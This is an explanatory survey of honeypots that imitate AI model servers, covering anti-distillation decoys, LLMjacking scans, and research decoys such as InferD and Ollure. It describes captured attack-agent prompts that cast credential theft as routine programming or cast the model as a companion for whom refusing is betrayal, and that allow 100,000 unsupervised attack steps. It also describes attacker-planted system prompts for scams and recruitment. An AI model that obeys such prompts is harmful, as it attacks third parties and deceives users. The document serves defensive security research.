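A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't see the queries people send to it, and people can alter the weights to remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) describes a defence he developed at Microsoft. He trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give fluent answers with a critical error once somebody has removed its refusals. The aim is to make the altered model untrustworthy, since its user can't tell which answers are wrong and acting on a wrong one is expensive. Russinovich tested eight models on requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the criteria he had set. Between 51% and 90% of these seven models' answers had flaws rated fatal in the evaluation, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for altered models without the defence.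 With 64 answers to each request, an attacker could still reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on one model, and for considerably more on some others. The defence also fails if the company has already published an unprotected version of the same model, and it can't alert the company to an attack. Russinovich says that making sure the false answers are safe is still an unsolved problem.

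### Use by AI companies

No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that it gives decoy answers to people who copy its models. Google says it recognised the campaign against Gemini in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. According to TechInformed, Google also described real-time defences intended to make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. Those defences could involve false answers, but they could equally involve shorter answers or hidden reasoning.

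The best evidence of a decoy in a commercial product comes from a leak. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

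A developer who blogs as alex000kim (2026) found a setting called "anti-distillation" in Claude Code's source code. When it is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to add descriptions of fake tools to the model's system prompt. A competitor who records the traffic to train a rival model would collect these along with the descriptions of real tools. The security company Trend Micro describes the same mechanism. If the rival model later tried to call a fake tool, that would also show where its training data came from, although the published accounts mention only spoiling the data.

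The leaked code shows that Anthropic built the request into its program, but not that Anthropic ever used the decoy. The setting depends on a switch that Anthropic controls remotely, and the leak doesn't include the code for the server that would add the fake tools. The setting also applies only to the command-line version of Claude Code when it is connected directly to Anthropic's service. alex000kim estimates that anyone serious about copying the model could get around the mechanism after about an hour with the source code, and concludes that Anthropic's real protection is probably legal.

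## 2022–2026: what security firms' decoy notebooks and model servers caught

Security companies run decoys on the public internet that imitate accidentally exposed notebooks and model servers. Intruders used the early decoys mainly to mine cryptocurrency. From late 2025, decoys also recorded people looking for language models they could use for free, and in 2026 several operators connected attack programs to decoys that they apparently mistook for working models. The companies have reported as many as 127,000 requests, but most of this traffic is scanning, and a few addresses can account for most of a reported total.

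### Notebooks and cryptominers

Aqua Security's *Threat Alert*, which SecurityWeek dates to 29 March 2022, describes what the company believed was the first ransomware attack on Jupyter notebooks. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Aqua Security had put a Jupyter server online with no password and filled it with actual notebooks and raw data files to make it look like part of a real business. The intruder downloaded an encryption library, pasted a short Python program into a text editor by hand and ran it. The program encrypts every file in a chosen folder and then deletes itself.

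No ransom note appeared. Aqua Security suggests that the intruder was experimenting, or that the honeypot timed out before the attack was over. The company ran the program in its own laboratory to see its full effect. The intruder had also downloaded a small text file that Aqua Security recognised from earlier attacks on notebooks. In those attacks, the intruders had installed cryptominers, which use a computer's processor to earn cryptocurrency for whoever installed them.

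Mining was much more common than ransomware. In DZone's *Real-World Cyberattacks Targeting Data Science Tools* (2023), an Aqua Security researcher reports that most intruders created a new user or added a login key so that they could return, then started a miner. Others installed a backdoor or tried to gain full control of the machine through recently published flaws. Aqua's decoys for JupyterLab, a newer version of the notebook software, also caught Mirai, which uses captured machines to flood websites with traffic. *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes another mining campaign that a Jupyter honeypot caught, which had versions for Windows and Linux.

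None of these accounts describes anyone copying a dataset or a trained model, although Aqua Security's decoy contained real data. Cryptocurrency mining makes money on any machine with a good processor, whereas stolen data is valuable only to a thief who can use or sell it. These intruders treated a notebook as an ordinary unprotected server, and a conventional honeypot would probably have caught many of them.

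### Scans for open models

The security company Sysdig says it coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* The attackers it saw that year used stolen cloud credentials to run their victims' paid models for free. Later attackers sold access on underground marketplaces. About two years after coining the word, Sysdig reported that someone had used an open Ollama server to power an automated attack tool.

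GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. It found two separate campaigns in this traffic.

The senders in the first campaign tried to make the decoys contact a machine the senders controlled. Ollama can download models on request, so an attacker can ask it to fetch a "model" from an address they control and wait for the connection. If the connection arrives, the attacker knows the server will send requests on their behalf, possibly to systems they can't reach themselves. The sessions came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool.

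GreyNoise judged the people behind this campaign to be "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters". Researchers routinely use the service that recorded the callbacks. However, the campaign reached 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, and GreyNoise thought the scale and timing suggested they were stretching the limits of acceptable research.

The second campaign began on 28 December. In 11 days, two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions, with requests for more than 73 models by name, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GreyNoise believes the sender was looking for misconfigured gateways that would pass requests on to paid services. The prompts were harmless. The most common was "hi", followed by a question about the number of states in the United States. Such prompts show whether a model is answering and can help identify it.

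GreyNoise attributed this campaign to a professional attacker building a list of targets, mainly because both addresses had also been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 other software flaws. That history makes innocent research less likely, but it doesn't show what the sender wanted from a working model. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in his own honeypot logs. He interpreted it as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

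### The resale of hijacked access

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, give evidence for that interpretation. They work for Pillar Security, whose decoy recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. They describe a trade with three stages:

1. Scanners find open model servers, partly through public search engines that catalogue machines on the internet.
2. Two to eight hours later on average, another machine tests the servers. It tries placeholder keys, lists the available models and checks the quality of their answers.
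3. An online marketplace sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the normal price.

Cohen and Fogel also wrote a version of the report with technical details, which gives the address the tests came from. It is one of the two addresses GreyNoise reported and was the source of 30,514 of the sessions on GreyNoise's decoys. The two companies therefore recorded at least some of the same activity, which GreyNoise interpreted as preparation for break-ins and Pillar as quality control before resale.

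The decoy recorded only the tests. Cohen and Fogel connect the tests to the marketplace through the network that hosts both, and report no case in which a customer of the marketplace reached their decoy. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes such a case with another decoy, summarising an entry of 31 August 2026 in the diary of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks. Somebody had added an AI honeypot to a service that offered "free" language models. The honeypot then received a genuine session from a programming assistant, including its history, the contents of files and a list of its tools. The programmer may not have known that the model belonged to someone else. Contact with a fake model server is therefore not always evidence of bad intent, and the server's operator may end up with an innocent person's files.

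Pillar's figures also need some care. Cohen and Fogel report an average of 972 sessions a day, which implies a period of

35,000 / 972 ≈ 36 days.

The detailed version gives the period as 40 days, which would make the average 875 sessions a day. The total of 35,000 sessions also covers several groups of attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for MCP servers. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and the marketplace, and they don't say how many of the sessions belong to Operation Bizarre Bazaar.

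### From scanning to use

Most visitors to a decoy only ask what is there. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, look like a powerful AI server. It advertised a capable programming model without safety training and a tool for retrieving passwords. The replies actually came from a small program that chose the best match from 500 saved answers.

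A public search engine listed the server within three hours, and requests about its abilities began an hour later. Over a month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at AI software. In the final week there were 175 attempts to use the model. If that week was typical, such attempts made up less than 1% of all requests. The attempted tasks included processing the documentation for a microprocessor and writing an erotic novel. One visitor tried to reach Anthropic's models through the server.

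Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, ran a larger network of decoys. It spread them over several cloud providers and regions to help distinguish a scan of the whole internet from an attack on a particular target, as it explains in *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*. It also limited what visitors could do, so that nobody could use the decoys to attack others.

Between 22 February and 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded about 60,000 requests that only checked whether a server was working and about 31,000 that asked for a list of its models. Another 446 prompts asked a model to identify itself. One address sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, a total of 20,952 messages. Another sent "hello" about 23,000 times while trying 40 different keys. If these greetings were among the 60,000 checks, as their wording suggests, the two addresses produced about 73% of those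 checks.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* gives a much smaller total of nearly 10,000 attack attempts, which evidently leaves out most of this scanning. Almost 3,000 of them aimed to make a LiteLLM gateway send its keys to the attacker's server. Nearly 600 more, from eight addresses, used a LiteLLM flaw made public on 10 April, and the first came within five days of that date. This interval is more useful to a company that runs LiteLLM than the larger totals, because it shows how quickly the company has to install a security update.

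### Attacks on the machine behind the model

Some visitors tried to take over the computer running the model. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, captured requests for its fake Ollama server to download and run an installer. The installer fetches a cryptominer and a backdoor that lets the attacker run commands on the machine.

To avoid notice, the malware disguises itself as a normal part of the operating system and limits itself to half the processor's capacity. It checks every 15 minutes that the miner is still running. Infected machines pass the mining traffic to one another, so a defender can't stop it by blocking a single address. Akamai doesn't report how many such requests its decoy received or over what period. Its analysis focuses on the malware and doesn't establish that the requests would have worked on a real Ollama server, which normally can't run a program just because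 a prompt asks for it.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who knew AI software well. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* covered the findings in early September 2026. On LiteLLM decoys, intruders read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory because the key wasn't stored in a file. Others abused a feature for testing connections to tools by submitting a fake tool, which installed a miner and then reported that the test had succeeded. On another decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator would be less likely to question it.

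Fixed replies have no program memory to search, so these decoys evidently ran real software and revealed methods that a low-interaction decoy would have missed. The evidence is weaker for Wiz's claim that attackers used hidden instructions to make AI agents run commands. Wiz saw the commands but not the prompts that caused them, and it says the example prompt in its report is a reconstruction. Wiz also gives no totals, so its findings show that these techniques exist but not how common they are.

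### How attackers' instructions reached the decoys

In an AI agent used for hacking, a program on the operator's side runs the tools, and a language model decides which tool to use next. The program and the model can be on different computers, and the operator only has to enter the model server's address in the program's settings. An operator who enters the address of somebody else's open server gets the model for free, and no commercial model provider can ban them.

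According to Zenity Labs, the model server keeps no memory between requests, so the program sends everything again each time, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of every tool. Whoever runs a decoy server can therefore read all of it.

Zenity Labs caught three operators this way in March 2026. The first sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, a publicly available agent that tests systems for security flaws, and directed it at a real French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering the agent. Zenity Labs says it blocked the attempt. The second operator sent descriptions of 150 hacking tools but named no target, so this may have been only a test. The third connected OpenAI's programming agent Codex and sent instructions meant to stop the model from refusing to analyse the inner workings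 of websites. The requests also included the name of an account, probably the operator's, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Symantec's decoy received the most complete set of instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describe the case, which Symantec published on 21 October 2026:

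1. Symantec put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI service. Most AI software accepts requests in the same format, so one scanner can find many different products.
2. In the summer of 2026, an attack program that searches for open models sent the decoy its entire working prompt, with about 74 tool descriptions. Its operators evidently expected a real model to carry out the instructions.
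3. The decoy recorded the request but didn't run any of the tools.
4. A day later, a request from another address asked the model to decode a piece of text. The text turned out to be a script that installs a cryptominer, and the decoy recorded that too.

The prompt told the model to search for more targets, break into websites built with common software, steal databases and passwords, and install miners. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. To overcome the safety training of commercial models, one part described reading passwords and keys as ordinary programming work. Another cast the model as a fictional companion for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. The script in the second request looked for folders used by security camera video software and hid the miner there.

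Symantec's decoy received an agent's instructions for attacking other people, whereas a conventional honeypot records what an attacker does to it. Without waiting for an attack, defenders could see which kinds of web software the agent was meant to exploit. They can also use such a prompt to recognise the same agent elsewhere. Zenity Labs advises companies to check the requests that reach their model servers for very long lists of tools, known phrases from attack agents and attempts to suppress refusals. The agent's operator can easily reword a phrase, but the agent can't work without describing its tools to the model. The check works only on servers whose owners record the full text of requests.

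The captured instructions show what the operators wanted, but not how well the program works. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* states that the attackers stole login credentials. The decoy ran nothing, so it could not have shown this. According to TechRadar, Symantec doesn't say how many systems the attackers compromised. It is also uncertain whether the same people sent both requests. Help Net Security implies that they did by calling the second address "rotated", but gives no evidence.

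### What the totals count

The largest totals come from five sets of decoys.

| Decoys | Period | Reported total | What is known about the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses sent 80,469 |
| Pillar, reported by Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | Several groups; 60% from an MCP campaign by late January |
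| Raspberry Pi, reported by Kaspersky | One month, published April 2026 | Over 113,000 requests | 23% aimed at AI software |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 91,000 status checks and requests for model lists | Two addresses probably sent about 44,000 |
| Symantec, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | From set-up to October 2026 | Over 127,000 requests | Mostly scanning and attempts to use stolen keys |

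These figures can't be added together or ranked. Some companies count requests and others count sessions, which may contain several requests. In GreyNoise's report, the five most common prompts of the second campaign appeared 88,570 times in total, more than the campaign's 80,469 sessions. Totals also grow with the number of decoys. A scanner that sends one request to every address on the internet leaves one record on a single decoy and 100 on a network of 100. Pillar's figure comes from one honeypot and Zenity's from a network.

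None of the totals measures the number of attackers. Two addresses sent 88% of GreyNoise's sessions, and one person could control both. GreyNoise thinks researchers probably sent many of the other 10,934. Counting addresses can also overstate the number of attackers, because one operator can rent hundreds of them. Tens of thousands of addresses contacted Symantec's decoy, but TechRadar points out that the company doesn't say how many attackers were behind them.

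Criminals and researchers are also hard to tell apart when they send the same requests. Zenity Labs acknowledges this but concludes that the scanning traffic it recorded was probably malicious, because there was so much of it and other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Both reasons are weak, since automated requests are easy to send in large numbers and a harmless research scanner can also end up on a warning list if it contacts enough machines. Nobody had flagged the three operators who connected attack tools to the decoys, though they were the most clearly hostile visitors in the data. Zenity Labs said that this called for more scrutiny.

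The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Pillar and Wiz end their reports by recommending their own products, and Zenity says it turns its findings into detection rules for customers. This interest may affect how the companies label the requests, though it is no reason to doubt that the requests arrived. GreyNoise counts a session with the message "hi" as an attack session, and TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* repeated the total as 91,000 attack sessions "against exposed AI systems", although the systems were decoys. The captured prompts and malware are better evidence than the totals, because other researchers can examine them and look for the same material in their own logs.

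### What public decoys miss

A public decoy records only people who search the internet for any open server. Someone who wants a particular company's model has no reason to visit an unrelated address, and might instead send an employee a fake login page or buy a stolen password. A public decoy also doesn't record a dishonest employee who copies a checkpoint or an intruder who is already moving through a private network.

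It also misses much of the original form of LLMjacking, the use of stolen keys, because a thief can send requests directly to the company that issued the key. Symantec's decoy recorded stolen keys only when people tried them on an unknown server, which is presumably a small part of how such keys are used.

Careful attackers may leave before they reveal anything. By the third week of the Raspberry Pi experiment, one widely used scanner had changed and was sending simple questions to check whether a live model was answering. A visitor who leaves after such a test looks like any other scan in the log. The researcher also saw nobody try to run programs on the server or take it over. Kaspersky found this surprising and thought it might point to gaps in the logging. Akamai and Wiz both recorded such attempts on their own decoys, so a decoy's log can be incomplete even for attackers who do visit.

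## 2026: research honeypots that imitate AI servers

Most security companies have revealed little about how their decoys answer visitors, but in 2026 university researchers published two decoys for AI servers with their source code. Neither decoy has a model behind it. Hammouchi and Lenzini, at the University of Luxembourg, built InferD, which imitates 14 services, including Ollama, LiteLLM, Jupyter and the commercial interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) presents Ollure, which imitates only Ollama but offers two levels of interaction.

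### Generated and prepared answers

A fake model server must return the right pages and error messages, as a fake web server does, and also answer questions that its operator can't predict. A real model would do this well because its answers make sense and fit the earlier messages. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based decoys with decoys that use a language model to write their replies. Attacking AI agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the decoys that used a model and 30.7 to the rule-based ones, so using a model gave the defender more to study.

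Those decoys imitated ordinary web applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart. Their attackers wanted to delete a database or change a password, and the model only made the decoy convincing. Visitors to a fake model server usually want the model itself. Kaspersky reports that almost all the attacks on the Raspberry Pi decoy aimed to use its resources. A working model could also help visitors attack somebody else. One operator in Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* was directing an attack tool at a real website and needed only a model that would answer.

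Cost is a smaller obstacle. In Vero and colleagues' experiments, a session often cost less than $1 for the attacker and the decoy together, or little more than a cent per request. Ollure received about 56,000 prompts in 84 days, so answering them with a real model at one cent each would have cost about $560. The bill would probably grow as visitors discovered that the model worked and sent it longer tasks.

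Hammouchi and Lenzini call their alternative "deception without inference", where inference means running a model to produce an answer. They write every reply in advance. When a request would make a real server act, such as by downloading a model or running a program, InferD records the request without carrying it out. Researchers can check and reproduce the prepared replies, and visitors have no model to manipulate. The decoy also never needs to contact another computer, so its operator can block all outgoing connections.

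They also count steady response times as an advantage over using a real model, but this argument is weak for a fake model server. A login prompt normally answers in milliseconds, so a slow model behind it looks wrong. Visitors expect a model server to take seconds, and longer for longer answers. A real model would reproduce this pattern unless it was much smaller and faster than the one it was imitating.

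An operator can also combine the two methods. Cobalt's decoy, Honey-AI, includes a fake remote login that can use a language model to answer typed commands. Visitors who try this login are looking for a computer to control rather than a model.

### One request through InferD

Between May and July 2026, InferD's fake LiteLLM gateway received requests to test a connection to an MCP tool. Each request named Python as the program to start and included an encoded script. A real gateway that accepted the request would have run the script. InferD handled it in five steps:

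1. *Record the sender's address.* InferD runs in a container, an isolated package of software. Traffic usually reaches a container through a gateway that replaces the sender's address with its own. No error appears, but every visitor in the log then seems to be the same machine. InferD avoids this by using the host computer's network connection directly.
2. *Inspect the request.* InferD checks whether it contains one of the planted keys, then looks for signs of an attack, such as encoded programs or unexpected web addresses. This general check flagged the script, although it matched no single known attack.
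3. *Choose a reply.* InferD picks a prepared reply and changes small details, such as the request's identification number. Interfaces that answer prompts have 40 to 60 prepared replies each, and lists of models have 15 to 20.
4. *Log the intent.* InferD stores the whole request, including the script, without running it.
5. *Block outgoing connections.* Every imitation service runs under one user account on the host. The kernel, the core of the operating system, stops that account from contacting other computers.

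The kernel discards a packet when three conditions hold:

account = honeypot, connection = new, destination ≠ this computer

InferD's replies still reach visitors because they travel over connections that the visitors opened. If a programming error made the fake Ollama server try to fetch a file from an attacker's address, the rule would block the first packet because it meets all three conditions. The rule covers only one account, so an attacker who gained administrator powers could remove it. InferD gives visitors no intended way to run code under any account, but operators cannot rule out an unknown flaw in its software.

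For the commercial imitations, a separate program called a proxy decrypts the traffic first and attaches a note with the sender's address to each request. InferD reads the address from that note. It ignores such notes from anyone else because a visitor could forge one.

### Ollure's two levels

Ollama has separate addresses for different jobs, such as listing models, downloading one or sending a prompt. Ollure's low-interaction version returns correctly formatted replies and error messages at all of them, but their content never changes. For example, a model stays on the list even after a visitor asks to delete it and receives a reply.

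The medium-interaction version keeps a record of what each visitor did until 30 minutes pass without a request. It identifies visitors by their network address and the name their software reports. When a visitor downloads a model, the honeypot adds it to the list of models that visitor sees.

It also tries to answer prompts. First it looks for the prompt in a dictionary of common questions and prepared answers. If the prompt isn't there, it checks for two patterns:

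- *Repetition:* for "Say hi", it extracts the requested word and returns "hi".
- *Arithmetic:* for "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", it calculates the answer and returns 56.

Elzer and colleagues chose these patterns because visitors kept sending questions of this kind.

Both versions wait before replying, because the software behind Ollure is faster than a real model. Elzer and colleagues called each of Ollama's functions ten times and based the delays on the results:

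| Request | Simulated delay |
|---|---|
| Version number or list of models | 91–152 milliseconds |
| Prompt to a model already in memory | 281–357 milliseconds to start, then 2.1–2.9 seconds |
| Prompt to a model not in memory | A further 52–54 seconds |
| Download of a new model | At least 22 seconds, rising with size to 512 seconds for 8 billion parameters |

A visitor who sends "Say hi" to a model that isn't in memory therefore waits almost a minute for a one-word reply, as they might on a real server with limited memory.

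### What visitors sent

Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of Ollure from 29 June to 20 September 2026, one of each level at a cloud provider in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network. They also describe HIVE-AI, a decoy by Yáñez and Tobón that imitates five AI services. HIVE-AI focuses on analysing the captured requests with a language model. Because attackers wrote them, the requests may contain instructions meant to mislead the model, and much of HIVE-AI's design deals with this danger.

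| | InferD | Ollure | HIVE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Eight weeks | 84 days | 20 days |
| Decoys | One server | Four servers | One site |
| Requests | 24,192 | 290,887 | 16,682 |
| Addresses | 2,342 | 2,793 | 1,229 |

About 79% of Ollure's traffic consisted of requests for information about the models or the service, much like the scanning described in Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI*. Another 19% consisted of attempts to use a model, and the remaining 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete one.

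Most prompts were tests. One interface received nearly all the prompts, and 60% of those were sums. In 172 cases, the sender told the model to pretend to be one of two more capable models, Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. Someone reselling access might do this to charge more, though the reason isn't clear from the requests. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

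The senders' aims are clearer from their attempts to change the server's models. Forty-five addresses asked the server to download models a total of 3,832 times, and 501 of these requests were for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Other requests replaced the model name with the location of a file, such as the server's password list, which a vulnerable server might disclose. Some requests to create a model contained a script for mining cryptocurrency.

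A few attackers targeted people who might use the server by trying to create models with the attackers' own standing instructions. One set of instructions contained a claim that hackers had found a flaw in the system and a request for a bitcoin donation. Another described a character called Drakonchik, who was to befriend users and recruit students and researchers for an AI research group. Anyone who used such a model on a real shared server would have received the attacker's message from a tool they trusted.

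InferD's most informative capture was the encoded script, which arrived 601 times from three addresses. Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded it and found a program for stealing access keys. It searches the memory settings of every running program for about 80 names that companies commonly use for keys, then reads LiteLLM's configuration file and looks for text that begins like a known type of key. It also tries to use the server's identity to open the company's password stores at cloud providers.

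The script hides the stolen keys in the description of a fake tool and returns them in the gateway's normal reply. A company that watches only for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft. Somebody was evidently still developing the program, because a second version appeared three days after the first and added support for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. All three addresses used the same unusual software name, which could mean one operator or several people sharing a tool.

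Nobody tried InferD's planted keys, but Hammouchi and Lenzini had not yet planted keys in the places where thieves look for leaked ones, so this doesn't show whether thieves would use a key they found. The researchers propose planting keys there next. InferD also recorded no long sequences of tool calls, and it failed to save the code that visitors sent to its fake Jupyter notebook. The researchers noticed the failure only when they analysed the data, and they plan to fix it.

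### What the interaction level changed

Elzer and colleagues ran Ollure's two levels at the same time, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Low interaction | Medium interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 203,303 | 87,584 |
| Addresses | 1,799 | 1,859 |
| Median requests per address on one decoy | 2 | 3 |
| Addresses that sent a decoy more than one request | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Most requests from one address to one decoy | 63,690 | 16,233 |
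| Requests to download a model | 179 | 3,653 |
| Requests to the chat interface | 1,021 | 1,820 |

The two levels attracted almost the same number of addresses, which is unsurprising because visitors can't judge a decoy's replies until they receive one. Better replies can affect only what visitors do next, and the typical visitor stayed slightly longer on the medium-interaction decoys.

The low-interaction decoys nevertheless received more than twice as many requests as the more interactive ones. One address sent almost a third of those requests. Elzer and colleagues associate the extra traffic with automated programs that keep retrying or checking the server. If programs retry after an unexpected response, a worse decoy can receive more requests, so an operator who compared the two levels by request counts could choose the wrong one.

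The large difference in download requests is also hard to interpret. At the cloud provider, 32 addresses sent 3,593 requests to the medium-interaction decoy, while 29 addresses sent 144 to the low-interaction one. A few visitors must have sent many requests each. Their tools may have continued because the new models appeared on the list, but the same few tools could also have caused the difference by chance. With only one decoy of each level at each location, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

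Location affected total traffic more than the level did. The two cloud decoys received 223,288 requests, more than three times as many as the two on the university network. About 65% of all addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so an operator with a single server would have missed many of them.

### How visitors recognise a fake model server

Sums alone made up almost 11% of all requests in Ollure's records, although the counts don't show how many different visitors sent them. That share suggests that traffic testing whether a model can reason is more common than the small minority Hammouchi and Lenzini expect. InferD's prepared replies would fail an arithmetic test unless one happened to contain the right number.

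Ollure's medium version can do sums, but visitors can use other tests. More than 1,500 prompts asked the model to reverse a random string of letters. No dictionary can contain the answers for random strings, and Elzer and colleagues describe rules only for arithmetic and repetition. They could easily add a rule for reversal, but they would need more rules as visitors invented new tests. Another 144 requests told the model to remember a word or asked for it back later, which requires a memory of the conversation.

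Repeated answers can also reveal a fixed collection. If a decoy chooses at random among 50 replies, the probability that n identical prompts produce at least one repeat is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/50)(1 − 2/50) … (1 − (n − 1)/50).

The chance of seeing a repeated reply is about 53% after nine prompts and 90% after 15. A repeat is certain once a visitor has sent more requests than there are replies, which is when Hammouchi and Lenzini write that repetition begins, but the visitor will probably see one much earlier. InferD varies a few words and numbers in each reply, so the visitor has to ignore small differences to recognise a repeat. Short repeated answers are weak evidence of a honeypot, because a real model also tends to give the same answer to "What is 7 multiplied by 8?"

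InferD's response time reveals more directly that it is a honeypot, because it answers a prompt in milliseconds, while a real model usually takes seconds. Ollure's delays are more realistic, but Elzer and colleagues measured them with three short questions. A real model takes longer to write a page than a word, so the same delay of two or three seconds would look wrong for a long answer.

A visitor can also ask the server to do something and check whether it happened. Ollure received 31 requests to download or upload models whose names were external web addresses. Most of these addresses belonged to a testing service that reports when a server contacts it, the same method GreyNoise saw in the Christmas campaign. A decoy that never makes outgoing connections fails this check, but failing it is weaker evidence of a decoy than getting a sum wrong, because a real server behind a strict firewall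 fails too.

Another clue that Ollure is a honeypot is that it stores changes separately for each visitor. Someone who creates a model from one address and looks for it from another won't find it, whereas all users of a real Ollama server share the same list of models.

InferD's commercial imitations can also differ from the real company's servers in their security certificates and the order of the headers in their replies, the kind of weakness that Vetterl and Clayton exploited in older honeypots. An attacker who doubts a server can easily try another, since a public search engine lists nearly 20,000 open Ollama servers, according to Elzer and colleagues.

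### Measuring recognition with Honeyval

When a visitor leaves, an operator can't tell whether the visitor recognised the decoy or had finished. Honeyval avoids this problem by letting AI agents attack decoys in a laboratory and report any they recognise. Vero and colleagues gave the agents 16 small web applications to attack, each with a goal such as deleting a table from a database.

If a test used only decoys, an agent could call everything fake and always be right. Vero and colleagues therefore had the same agents attack real versions of the applications, some secure and some with a flaw. This shows how often the agents mistake a real application for a decoy and how well they can break in. The researchers also ran ordinary, harmless tests on the decoys to check that they worked like the real applications.

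On average, the agents recognised decoys that used a language model in 24% of sessions, and rule-based decoys far more often. The table shows results for attacks by Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. DiffusionGemma is a faster model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and Trapster is existing honeypot software.

| What produced the replies | Sessions in which the agent recognised the decoy | Harmless tests passed | Delay |
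|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 97% | 2.5 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash with saved replies | 59% | 81% | 2.5 seconds |
| DiffusionGemma | 50% | 89% | 0.6 seconds |
| DiffusionGemma with saved replies | 79% | 81% | 0.2 seconds |
| Trapster with fixed patterns | 97% | 6% | About 1 millisecond |

Reusing saved replies made the decoys easier to recognise, even when it made them faster. The agents often said they were suspicious because a reply contradicted an earlier one, and a saved reply can't reflect what the current visitor has just done. They also repeatedly cited slow answers and timeouts, although Vero and colleagues found no clear relationship between a decoy's delay and how often the agents recognised it. Trapster did badly partly because its developers never intended it to imitate custom applications like these.

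Gemini CLI's judgement was poor in any case. In one comparison it recognised 33% of the decoys but also called 26% of the real applications decoys. If one target in 200 were a decoy, an attacker who trusted these judgements would skip about 157 real applications for every decoy avoided:

(199 × 0.26) / (1 × 0.33) ≈ 157.

The operator can also change the instructions given to the model behind a decoy. When Vero and colleagues told the model to convince attackers that the application was secure, the average session grew from 78.5 to 101.9 requests, but the recognition rate rose from 24% to 45%. A defender who wants to study attackers might accept the higher recognition rate in exchange for longer sessions, but one who wants the decoy to stay hidden would not.

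Models also make mistakes when they imitate servers. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 imitated remote-login servers and had trouble giving the correct date and time.

Honeyval's figures don't apply directly to fake model servers, because its decoys imitate ordinary web applications and its attackers are AI agents, which behave differently from simple scanners and may differ from human experts. But researchers could easily adapt the method by sending the same agents to InferD, both levels of Ollure and a real Ollama server, then comparing how often the agents called each one fake. That would show whether Ollure's sums and delays fool anyone, which its traffic records can't show.

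### Entrapment, privacy and harm to others

In American law, entrapment is a defence for people whom government agents persuaded to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit. Operators often worry about it, but a private company that leaves a decoy on the internet for scanners to find is not the government and persuades nobody. The prevailing ethical view is similar, according to Hammouchi and Lenzini. Researchers may deceive visitors passively if they don't attack third parties, don't entice people who would otherwise have done nothing, and don't let the decoy relay attacks. Elzer and colleagues likewise never advertised their decoys.

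Hammouchi and Lenzini propose the more active step of deliberately spreading fake keys. A curious person might come across a key in a public code repository and try it. The operator would learn that somebody used the key, but not whether that person was a thief.

Privacy causes more difficulty. Both research groups work in the European Union, where a network address can count as personal data. Elzer and colleagues disguised the addresses before publishing their records and the captured requests, but they don't describe doing the same for the prompts, which can contain names, private documents or passwords.

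Some of that material may belong to innocent people. OffSeq describes a programmer whose files reached a decoy through a "free" model service. This case is probably a counterexample to Hammouchi and Lenzini's argument that their deception doesn't harm anyone who isn't scanning or breaking in. An operator should expect to receive such material and decide beforehand who may read it and when to delete it.

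When a visitor tries a stolen key on a fake commercial interface, the honeypot's operator acquires a working key that belongs to the victim. Testing it would be unauthorised use, so the operator can only report it to the company that issued it.

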